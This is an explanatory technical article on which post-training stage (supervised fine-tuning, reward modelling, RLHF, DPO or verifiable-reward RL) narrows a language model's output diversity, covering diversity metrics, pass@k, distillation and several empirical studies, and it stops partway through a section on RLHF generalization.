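# Which post-training stage narrows a language model's outputs: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling or reinforcement learning

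## The training stages and how diversity is measured

A large language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) and drawing one from them. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. It has several stages, and developers usually save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, at the end of each. The sequence of checkpoints from a base model to one final model is a *lineage*.

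Because the model draws its words at random, it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Post-training reduces that variation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) estimated in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that sixteen answers to one prompt were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers from a base model and about 1.8 from its post-trained versions.

Any of three post-training stages could cause the loss of diversity. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and may teach it too few ways of answering. Reward modelling trains a second model to score answers, and those scores may favour one kind of answer. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, and may concentrate its probability on a handful of them whatever the score favours.

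### The pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It takes the base model and a set of prompts with example answers, which people or another model wrote. Where a model (the teacher) wrote them, the procedure is *distillation*. The loss is the next-token prediction loss of pretraining, here computed on the answer only:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example answer, and $\pi$ is the model's probability. Training lowers the loss by making the example answers more probable. The trained model is the SFT checkpoint.

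The *reward model* is trained on different data. Each example has a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that a person or an AI system preferred. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, start from the base model and add a layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The usual loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The reward model writes no text, so it has no output diversity of its own, and it can affect the assistant only through a procedure that uses its scores.

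Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known such procedure. It starts from the SFT checkpoint and needs only prompts. The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), raises the probability of answers that score better than expected. Left alone, this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a charge for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the SFT checkpoint. The reward that Kirk and colleagues maximize is

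$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$, which Kirk and colleagues set at 0.05, controls how heavily this divergence is penalised.

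A developer can also use the reward model without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the SFT checkpoint generates N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the same preference pairs but skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

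The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it replaces the reward score with the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. DPO therefore combines reward modelling and reinforcement learning in one step.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check. Each prompt comes with a way to check the answer, such as the known final answer to a mathematics problem or tests for a program, and the reward depends on whether the model's answer passes. Current recipes often place this stage last, after SFT and DPO.

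Two sets of models recur in the evidence. Kirk and colleagues trained summarization models from Meta's LLaMA 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. Its Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while its Instruct models answer directly.

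| Stage | Kirk and colleagues, summarization | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reddit posts with summaries, from a set of about 120,000 | About 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models | About 2.2 million examples from many sources, starting from the Think SFT checkpoint |
| Preferences | Reward model on about 64,000 comparisons, then PPO | DPO on about 200,000 pairs | DPO on about 260,000 pairs |
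| Checkable rewards | None | About 105,000 prompts, no KL penalty | Same stage as Think |

Olmo 3 has a third line, RL-Zero, in which reinforcement learning with checkable rewards starts from the base model, without SFT or DPO first.

### Per-input and across-input diversity

Diversity can mean two things, and a model can have plenty of one and little of the other. *Per-input diversity* is how much several answers to the same prompt differ. *Across-input diversity* is how much answers to different prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues sample 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compute both from the same pool. With $O_i$ for the set of answers to prompt $i$, $O_i[1]$ for the first answer in that set, and $D$ for any measure that turns a set of texts into a number:

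$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{N} O_i[1]\Big)$$

A model that always gives the same summary of a given post, but a different summary for each post, has no per-input diversity and high across-input diversity. A drop in across-input diversity is more surprising than a drop in per-input diversity, because it means the model's answers resemble one another even when the questions do not. Older work on dialogue systems mostly reported across-input diversity, measured with one reply per conversation over a whole test set. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) calls this test set diversity and separates it from multi-response diversity, which is its focus.

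### The measures

Most of the evidence comes from six measures. Four compare the output texts, one uses the model's probabilities, and one counts successes. Sampling temperature, chat templates and answer length can also affect the results.

The oldest counts words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number. The trouble is length: each extra word adds to the total, but adds to the distinct count only if it has not appeared before, so longer texts score lower. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replace the total with the number of distinct tokens one would expect from uniform random draws:

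$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $N$ is the distinct count, $C$ the total count and $V$ the vocabulary size. EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real language is nothing like a uniform draw. Still, when they compared ten dialogue systems, the adjusted score tracked human ratings somewhat better than the raw one, though both scores measure only wording.

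SBERT distance is meant to measure how much a set of answers differs in meaning. A sentence-embedding model, Sentence-BERT or a relative of it, converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. SBERT distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when the answers say much the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common. Below, "semantic diversity" refers to SBERT distance.

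NLI diversity measures how logically compatible the answers are. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst run an NLI classifier on every ordered pair of answers and add 1 for each contradiction, 0 for each neutral pair and −1 for each entailment. Karouzos and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities and rescale the result, so that 0 means the answers entail one another, 1 means neutrality, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. They leave out programming tasks, where entailment makes no sense.

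The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrows from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. Take $n$ answers, put their pairwise similarities into a matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They are non-negative and sum to 1, so they behave like a probability distribution, and the score is the exponential of its entropy:

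$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score of $n$ answers is 1 when they are all identical and $n$ when no two have anything in common. Suppose sixteen answers fall into equal groups, identical within a group and unrelated between groups. With two, four and eight groups, the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8, while the average pairwise distance is 0.53, 0.80 and 0.93, already close to its maximum of 1. This makes the Vendi score easier to interpret when answers are diverse. However, it is not independent evidence when researchers compute it from the same embeddings as the SBERT distance, as Karouzos and colleagues do and acknowledge.

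Token-level entropy is computed without comparing answers. At each position, it is $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$, where $\pi(v)$ is the model's probability that the next token is $v$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Researchers then average over positions. Entropy is high where many tokens are about equally probable and zero where one is certain. The average can overstate or understate how much answers differ in meaning. Entropy is high where a model spreads its probability over "begin", "start" and "commence", even though the three words mean the same thing. If the only uncertain token in an answer is an opening "yes" or "no", the average is low even though the two possible answers have opposite meanings.

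The last measure, pass@k, applies only where answers are right or wrong. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that presented the programming model Codex. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes about 56% over sixteen. In practice nobody knows $p$. Evaluators draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

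$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, assumes that the $n$ answers are independent draws for the same prompt. The measure enters the debate on diversity because it exposes a model that has stopped exploring. Imagine two problems and two models. One model solves each problem half the time; the other always solves the first and never the second. Both score 50% with a single attempt. With sixteen attempts the first model scores almost 100% and the second still 50%. Pass@k does not show whether the correct answers differ from one another, a limit that *LUMOS* (2026) notes as well, and sixteen copies of one correct proof would earn full marks.

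### Four sentences, one point

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, give a small example in which two diversity measures disagree. The task is to write sentences that use the words walk, dog, take, park and couple. In one set, all four sentences say that a couple walks its dog in the park every morning or every evening, each in a different word order. The sentences in the other set differ more in content. In one the couple leaves the dog behind, and another is about the dog's enjoyment.

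| Measure (higher = more diverse) | Four rewordings | Four different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between sentences, inverted | 0.593 | 0.486 |
| Vendi score on sentence embeddings | 1.916 | 2.689 |

The overlap measure ranks the rewordings as the more diverse set because shuffled phrases share fewer three-word runs. The Vendi score ranks them as the less diverse set. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so a training stage that taught a model to rephrase one idea fluently could appear to increase diversity on the overlap measure and reduce it on the Vendi score.

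In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested how far each measure can be trusted on content. They asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, and to vary the wording in both cases. On the dialogue portion of those data, Stasaski and Hearst list the rank correlation between each measure and the level the workers were aiming for: 0.34 for plain distinct n-grams, 0.59 for Sentence-BERT similarity, 0.59 for NLI diversity and 0.63 for human raters. So the embedding and NLI measures come close to human raters on short replies. It is much less certain that they do so for answers several paragraphs long.

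### What it means to attribute a loss to a stage

Suppose a base model has a semantic diversity of 0.30, its SFT checkpoint 0.20 and its RLHF checkpoint 0.12 (invented figures). The simplest way to attribute the loss to each stage is to subtract, which gives 0.10 for SFT and 0.08 for RLHF. Each of these is a *checkpoint difference*. Anyone with the saved checkpoints can easily compute the differences, which add up to the total loss.

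Each difference, though, combines the effects of the training method, the data, the number of training steps and the model's state at the start of the stage. The starting state matters because a model whose outputs have already narrowed has less diversity left to lose. The data matters too: with more varied example answers, the same method might have produced a difference of 0.03 instead of 0.10.

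Attribution can also mean a stage's *controlled effect*, the difference it makes when everything else stays fixed. Measuring this takes at least two runs that share a starting checkpoint and differ in one respect. The best-of-16 comparison by Kirk and colleagues partly meets this requirement. Best-of-16 and RLHF share an SFT checkpoint and a reward model but use the scores differently, so a gap between them suggests an effect of the optimization rather than the reward model.

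It is hard to fully separate the effect of a training method from that of its data, partly because SFT learns from example answers and a reward model from comparisons, so no dataset serves both in the same form. Karouzos and colleagues get closer than most by following model lineages that share a recipe but differ in data. But Olmo 3's Instruct SFT begins from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the starting point varies along with the data. Karouzos and colleagues therefore write that the stage where diversity is lost "co-varies" with data composition.

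Most published evidence comes from measuring differences between checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues state that no earlier study had isolated the training method from the training data. The reward model's effect is even harder to isolate because it adds no checkpoint to the lineage, so comparing checkpoints attributes its effect to the stage that used its scores. Only a controlled comparison that changes the reward while keeping the optimizer fixed, or the reverse, can separate their effects.

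## Supervised fine-tuning and training on other models' outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can narrow a model's outputs even though it uses the same loss as pretraining, which leaves the model with varied outputs. This is especially puzzling because the loss heavily penalises a model for leaving out answers that appear in the training data.

### What minimises the loss

Let $p$ be the distribution of answers in the training data and $f$ the model's distribution. The average SFT loss, called cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

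$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\log f(y\mid x) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,f)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, so minimising the loss means minimising the divergence from the data to the model, or forward KL. This divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer in the data approaches zero. The KL penalty in RLHF is measured in the other direction, from the trained model to the reference model, so a model can drop some of the reference model's answers with only a modest increase in the penalty.

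The ideal SFT model reproduces the variety of its data exactly. Outputs narrow if the data are less varied than the base model's answers, or if training on a finite dataset makes the model's distribution more concentrated than the data's. Both can happen in the same run.

### One answer per prompt

SFT datasets usually contain a single answer for each prompt. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out how training on one such example changes the model's scores. A language model gives each candidate token a raw score (a logit) and converts the scores to probabilities, written $f$. If token $i$ is the correct next token, a training step raises its score in proportion to $1-f(i)$ and lowers the score of every other token $j$ in proportion to $f(j)$. In the paper's example, four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and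 0.1, and the third is correct. Its score rises by 0.8 units, while the others fall by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

Li and colleagues object that this update makes every alternative token less likely, including sensible ones. Training on "I like coffee", for example, makes "tea" less likely in the same place. They also object that the update keeps raising the correct token's probability until it reaches 1.

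However, the objection applies only when the data contain a single answer for a context. When they contain several, the updates partly cancel, and the average change in the score of token $j$ is proportional to $p(j)-f(j)$, which is zero once the model matches the data. Li and colleagues accept this for pretraining, where text is plentiful, but attribute the problem to SFT datasets, which are small and cover few of the possible answers.

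How much an SFT model's answers to a single prompt vary depends on how closely it fits individual training examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 similar word problems, each with one solution, and half the solutions use algebra and half use a diagram. A model that learns only what the problems have in common minimises its loss by giving each method a probability of one half. A model that memorises the prompts can lower its training loss further by becoming nearly certain of the method used for each one. If it is just as certain on new problems, its repeated answers to any one problem will look alike. Algebra and diagrams will still be equally common across many problems, so per-input diversity collapses while across-input diversity barely changes.

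### A perfect fit to two teachers

A model's outputs can narrow without memorisation. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem by algebra, drawing a diagram, working backwards or trial and error, with the invented probabilities in the first row below. The entropy of this distribution is 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and its exponential, 3.6, is the effective number of approaches.

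| Source of answers | Algebra | Diagram | Backwards | Trial and error | Entropy (nats) | Effective approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Both teachers in equal shares | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 2.4 |

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the base model on answers from the two teachers, and the student matches the distribution of those answers exactly. The student then has the distribution in the last row, and its effective number of approaches has fallen by a third, without overfitting or any reward. The chance that at least one of sixteen answers to a problem uses trial and error falls from 81% to 15%. On a problem that only trial and error solves, pass@16 falls by the same amount.

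Adding teachers makes the data more varied here only if the teachers differ. A third teacher that resembled the first would add almost no variety. If the third teacher instead worked backwards 85% of the time, used each of the other methods 5% of the time, and wrote a third of the data, the effective number of methods would rise to 3.3. SFT can even widen a model's outputs if the data are more varied than the base model's own answers.

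How developers sample from a teacher also affects how varied the student's outputs are. For a single choice, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the base model were its own teacher, this would reduce the effective number from 3.6 to 2.9. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) reports, from simulations and language models, that distillation concentrates the student on outputs the teacher gives high probability, most strongly when the teacher has low entropy, for instance because of a low temperature.

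Real students do not fit their teachers perfectly, and this leaves their outputs more diverse. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), a language model's entropy after SFT matches its cross-entropy loss. That loss is the entropy of the data plus any remaining divergence, so in a toy model, a student trained with forward KL has more entropy than its teacher by exactly that divergence. If 0.1 nats remained in the example above, the student would have about 2.7 effective approaches, compared with 2.4 for the teachers and 3.6 for the base model. On this account, the narrowing comes from the teachers' text, and training with forward KL slightly reduces it.

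### Training for more epochs

Training longer on the same data shows the effect of fitting the examples too closely. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, reported that pass@1 rises during SFT on mathematical reasoning while pass@k soon falls, and that later reinforcement learning does not restore pass@k. Their longer paper, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), describes the experiments.

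They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They saved checkpoints during training and drew 100 solutions per test problem from each. Pass@1 kept improving to the end, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. On GSM8K, they also measured the diversity of Gemma's solutions by the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the semantic similarity of the full texts. By all three measures, the solutions became more alike with further training.

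Dang and colleagues explain the split between pass@1 and pass@k with a bound. Let $\rho_x$ be the chance of solving problem $x$ in one attempt. For $k \geq 2$, averaging over problems,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1-\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho_x]\big)^2+\text{Var}(\rho_x)\Big)^{k/2}$$

The first term inside the brackets is the squared average error rate, and the second is the variance of success rates across problems. SFT reduces the average error, which raises the bound. It also pushes the success rate on each problem towards 0 or 1, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. This increases the variance, which lowers the bound. Gemma's histogram of error rates did split into two peaks as training went on.

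Dang and colleagues found the same pattern in a much simpler system, a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs trained to separate two overlapping clouds of points. Once it had separated the training examples, its weights kept growing, its predictions on new points moved towards certainty, and pass@k dropped while pass@1 rose. The experiment has no teacher and no variety of style to lose, so overconfidence is enough to produce the pattern.

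Pass@k falls less sharply than the workshop paper's phrase "rapidly deteriorates" suggests, at least for small $k$. In the longer paper, Qwen's best pass@8 over all SFT checkpoints is 0.760, compared with 0.737 at the last one. Even this gap is uncertain, because the paper's main text attributes matching best-checkpoint figures for pass@2 and pass@4 to Gemma. The same tables show that the models can still produce other answers, but repeated sampling keeps returning the same few. Ordinary sampling reaches a pass@4 of about 0.67, whereas trying the model's four most probable distinct answers would give 0.83.

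A further experiment by Dang and colleagues suggests that the late part of training causes the fall in pass@k. They averaged the weights of each later checkpoint with those of the checkpoint after one epoch, and the averaged models' pass@1 and pass@k both rose throughout SFT. The data and loss were unchanged, so the content of the examples alone cannot explain why pass@k fell in the ordinary checkpoints. Raising the sampling temperature also restored variety but produced more wrong answers.

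The effect weakens with larger and more varied data. Dang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The share of distinct answers fell again, but on thirty competition problems pass@1 rose steadily, and pass@16 and pass@32 also improved, though more slowly than before. Pass@k rose despite the lower diversity because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss.

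These findings are disputed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting points and finds that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly improve along with pass@1. It concludes that the evidence does not support diversity collapse. This casts doubt on the claim that reinforcement learning narrows outputs, but the comparison does not vary the length of SFT, and a rise in pass@k does not by itself rule out narrower outputs.

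### Six models, one dataset

Dang and colleagues worked mainly with small models on mathematics. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested larger models on open-ended writing. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers from a single OpenAI model, and compared each model before and after. Mistral 12B, OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 12B had only been pretrained, but the other three may already have had some post-training.

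The diversity measure is Self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases between different answers to the same prompt, scored from 0 to 100. A higher score means less diversity.

| Self-BLEU (higher = less diverse) | Stories, before | Stories, after SFT | Short prompts, before | Short prompts, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
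| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi 4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap rose for all six models on short prompts, and on stories it roughly doubled for all but Qwen 3. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the exception to earlier post-training, since Qwen 3 tried to reason step by step even without an instruction template. Its outputs were therefore already narrow before SFT, so its before-and-after difference is weak evidence of SFT's effect.

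The six models were more alike at the end than at the start. On stories, they began between 9.3 and 24.9 and finished between 22.3 and 24.8. On short prompts, five of them finished within about two points of one another. This is expected if the data largely determined the outcome, as in the two-teacher example. But the models also shared a training recipe, which could have contributed to the similarity.

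Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because base models go off topic, and answers that do so in different ways have little text in common. A language model judge scored the answers from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency, and every model's score rose after SFT (OLMo 2's rose from 3.7 to 4.8 on stories). Self-BLEU also measures only wording, so the table doesn't show how much the content of the stories converged.

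### Changing the loss while keeping the data

The diversity of a fine-tuned model's outputs depends on the loss function as well as the data. Klypa and Cherednichenko suspect that ordinary cross-entropy makes the model forget things it learned in pretraining and neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. They test a loss aimed at each problem.

They use GEM, the method Li and colleagues proposed, to counter forgetting. GEM takes probability mainly from the tokens the model currently rates highest, so less likely tokens lose little. They use focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, for the rare patterns. For OLMo 2 on short prompts, cross-entropy had raised Self-BLEU from 13.9 to 45.0, while focal loss gave 29.0, GEM 27.0 and a combination of the two 21.3. Quality scores were 4.1 or 4.2, close to the cross-entropy model's 4.3.

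Li and colleagues found a similar contrast with Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from GPT-4 and several other models. The average token-level entropy was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the cross-entropy model solved 32.7% in a single attempt and the GEM model 32.6%. With 100 attempts, they solved 75.5% and 82.5%. Cross-entropy had thus removed some useful alternatives without improving single answers. Adding weight decay or random input noise, two common remedies for overfitting, to cross-entropy training left the entropy almost unchanged, at 0.41 and 0.43.

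These results are weaker evidence about why GEM raises diversity than they look. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. A model that fitted the data perfectly under GEM would have probabilities proportional to $p^{\beta}$ (GEM's $\beta$, not the KL coefficient), which are flatter than the data. With Li and colleagues' setting of 0.7, the two-teacher mixture would yield about 2.8 effective approaches instead of 2.4. Trial and error would have a probability of 0.03, compared with 0.01 in the data and 0.10 in the base model. GEM could therefore raise diversity by flattening the teachers' distribution, without preserving what the base model knew. Klypa and Cherednichenko note that real fine-tuning stops well short of the perfect fit, so GEM is not merely cross-entropy with a higher sampling temperature.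 It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of the gain comes from flattening.

### Who wrote the answers

The worked example implies that a model trained on the outputs of one or two others should narrow more than a model trained on the outputs of many. In the closest large-scale test, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning traces from two teachers removed 62% of the Olmo 3 base model's semantic diversity, more than SFT on broader data did. Few experiments vary the number of teachers directly, and most of those measure something other than narrowing.

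*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) describes a model for telecommunications questions and compares SFT on a single teacher's reasoning with SFT on a mixture from several teachers. Each SFT model then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures are for telecom mathematics and for the analysis of network logs:

| | Single teacher: mathematics | Single teacher: logs | Several teachers: mathematics | Several teachers: logs |
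|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.0 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The model trained on several teachers' outputs was less accurate than the single-teacher model after SFT but more accurate after reinforcement learning. This would be expected if it had kept more approaches for reinforcement learning to choose among, but the paper reports accuracy, not output diversity. The claim that the gap "attributes cleanly to teacher diversity" is also too strong, because only the multi-teacher pipeline matched its generators to different types of question.

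*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human-written with model-written data more directly. It fine-tunes Llama models on text from one model, from several models or from people, and finds statistically significant differences in lexical diversity between the models trained on human text and those trained on either kind of model text. The measure covers variety within a single response and across a collection of responses, but not between repeated answers to one prompt, so the per-input effect of human data remains open.

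A model can also act as its own teacher. In the procedure studied in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the student produces answers, and the teacher is the same model after it has seen one of the correct ones. The paper gives an example with 100 possible actions in four equal blocks, two of which earn a reward. An ideally diverse model would use both rewarded blocks, but self-distillation always collapsed onto the one to which the starting model gave slightly more probability. That block supplied more of the correct samples, which shifted the teacher towards it, and the teacher then shifted the student further the same way. No strength of KL penalty prevented this, although a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with any positive penalty kept both blocks. The example is deliberately minimal, and the loop depends on the teacher's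 distribution moving with the student's, so a fixed teacher does not create it.

### Studies that find little or no narrowing

Karouzos and colleagues present their SFT result as a challenge to Guo, Shang and Clavel's *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Guo and colleagues followed an earlier OLMo model through pretraining, SFT on Tülu 2 (a mixture of instruction datasets) and DPO. They asked it to continue stories from 10,000 prompts by Reddit users, and scored the variety of its vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. They write that SFT "has minimal impact on any diversity metric".

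Li and colleagues' own comparison with a base model also shows very little. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer 100 questions 32 times each, before and after ordinary SFT:

| Higher = more diverse | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| 100 minus Self-BLEU | 73.6 | 71.1 |
| Semantic diversity (× 100) | 14.2 | 13.9 |

The losses are between 2% and 3.5%, although the paper calls the reduction significant. Klypa and Cherednichenko started from the same base model, and its Self-BLEU on short prompts rose from 12.2 to 44.5.

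Part of that contrast probably comes from how the base model was prompted. Li and colleagues put five worked examples before each question so that the base model would answer properly, and they acknowledge that this slightly restricts its outputs. Without examples, a base model produces more varied text, some of it irrelevant, so fine-tuning can reduce its variety more. The difference in data would also make a smaller loss likely for Li and colleagues, because UltraFeedback contains answers from several models and Alpaca from one.

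The most likely explanation for Guo and colleagues' result is the kind of diversity they measured. They generated one story per prompt, so they measured across-input diversity, whereas Karouzos and colleagues, Klypa and Cherednichenko, and Li and colleagues measured per-input diversity. Overfitting of the kind Dang and colleagues describe could therefore remove most per-input diversity without affecting a score like Guo and colleagues'.

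Karouzos and colleagues offer another reason, the breadth of the training data. Tülu 2's data comes from many sources and Olmo 3 Think's from two teacher models, so a smaller effect is plausible for Tülu 2 on any measure. Both explanations could be true, and the published comparisons do not distinguish between them.

Other explanations are less convincing. Story writing does not by itself prevent narrowing, since Klypa and Cherednichenko found that overlap doubled on stories for a later OLMo model. Sampling temperature is also an unlikely explanation, because Guo and colleagues used 0.6, as did Karouzos and colleagues. Guo and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions beyond story generation without further tests.

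*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies how much stories written for the same prompt differ, using 53 Reddit prompts with 50 human-written stories each as a benchmark. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as finding the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. SFT could still cause a considerable loss, as long as it is smaller than DPO's.

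## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning and best-of-16 sampling

SFT can narrow a model's outputs, but many researchers attribute the narrowing to RLHF, the stage that follows. They usually cite a study by Kirk and colleagues, released in October 2023 and published at ICLR in 2024. Earlier papers had found that RLHF makes outputs more alike, but only in specific settings and with simple word-overlap measures. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 using several measures and found that RLHF generalizes better than SFT but produces much less diverse outputs. Both findings hold under narrower conditions than later citations suggest.

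### How the study worked

The main experiments used LLaMA 7B. For summarization, Kirk and colleagues trained every model themselves. SFT made one pass through the Reddit data, in which each post has a summary by its author. PPO then ran for 750 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.05. At each step the model wrote 256 summaries for the reward model to score, about 192,000 in total. Kirk and colleagues tried five learning rates and kept the run with the highest reward on validation posts.

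For instruction following, they used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for experiments with human feedback. These models also started from LLaMA 7B. The SFT data paired instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the reward model learned from human comparisons of the SFT model's answers.

Kirk and colleagues tested best-of-16 as a third method on both tasks, sampling its candidates at temperature 0.7 because it performed worse at temperature 1. To compare the diversity of SFT and RLHF outputs, they sampled at temperature 1 and computed EAD, semantic diversity and NLI diversity.

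### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

GPT-4 judged quality by choosing the better of the model's answer and a reference answer to each prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer. Kirk and colleagues measured win rates on prompts like those in training (in distribution) and on different ones (out of distribution), and they call the difference between the two the generalization gap.

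| Test prompts | Unlike training? | Win rates, highest first | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | No | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | |
| News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail | Yes | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| New instructions generated like the training set | No | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | |
| AlpacaEval, drawn from several public instruction sets | Yes | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
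| Sequential Instructions, with several steps per prompt | Yes, the hardest shift | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but that alone does not show that it generalizes better. Suppose RLHF wins 50% of comparisons on familiar prompts and 30% on unfamiliar ones, while SFT wins 40% and 20% (invented figures). RLHF is better on both sets, but both models drop 20 points when the prompts change. The results on news articles and AlpacaEval followed this pattern. RLHF's performance dropped clearly less than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues write that on easier shifts RLHF "generalises similarly or slightly worse than SFT".

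Another comparison slightly favours RLHF. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers directly, without a reference, RLHF and best-of-16 had win rates against SFT about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution instructions.

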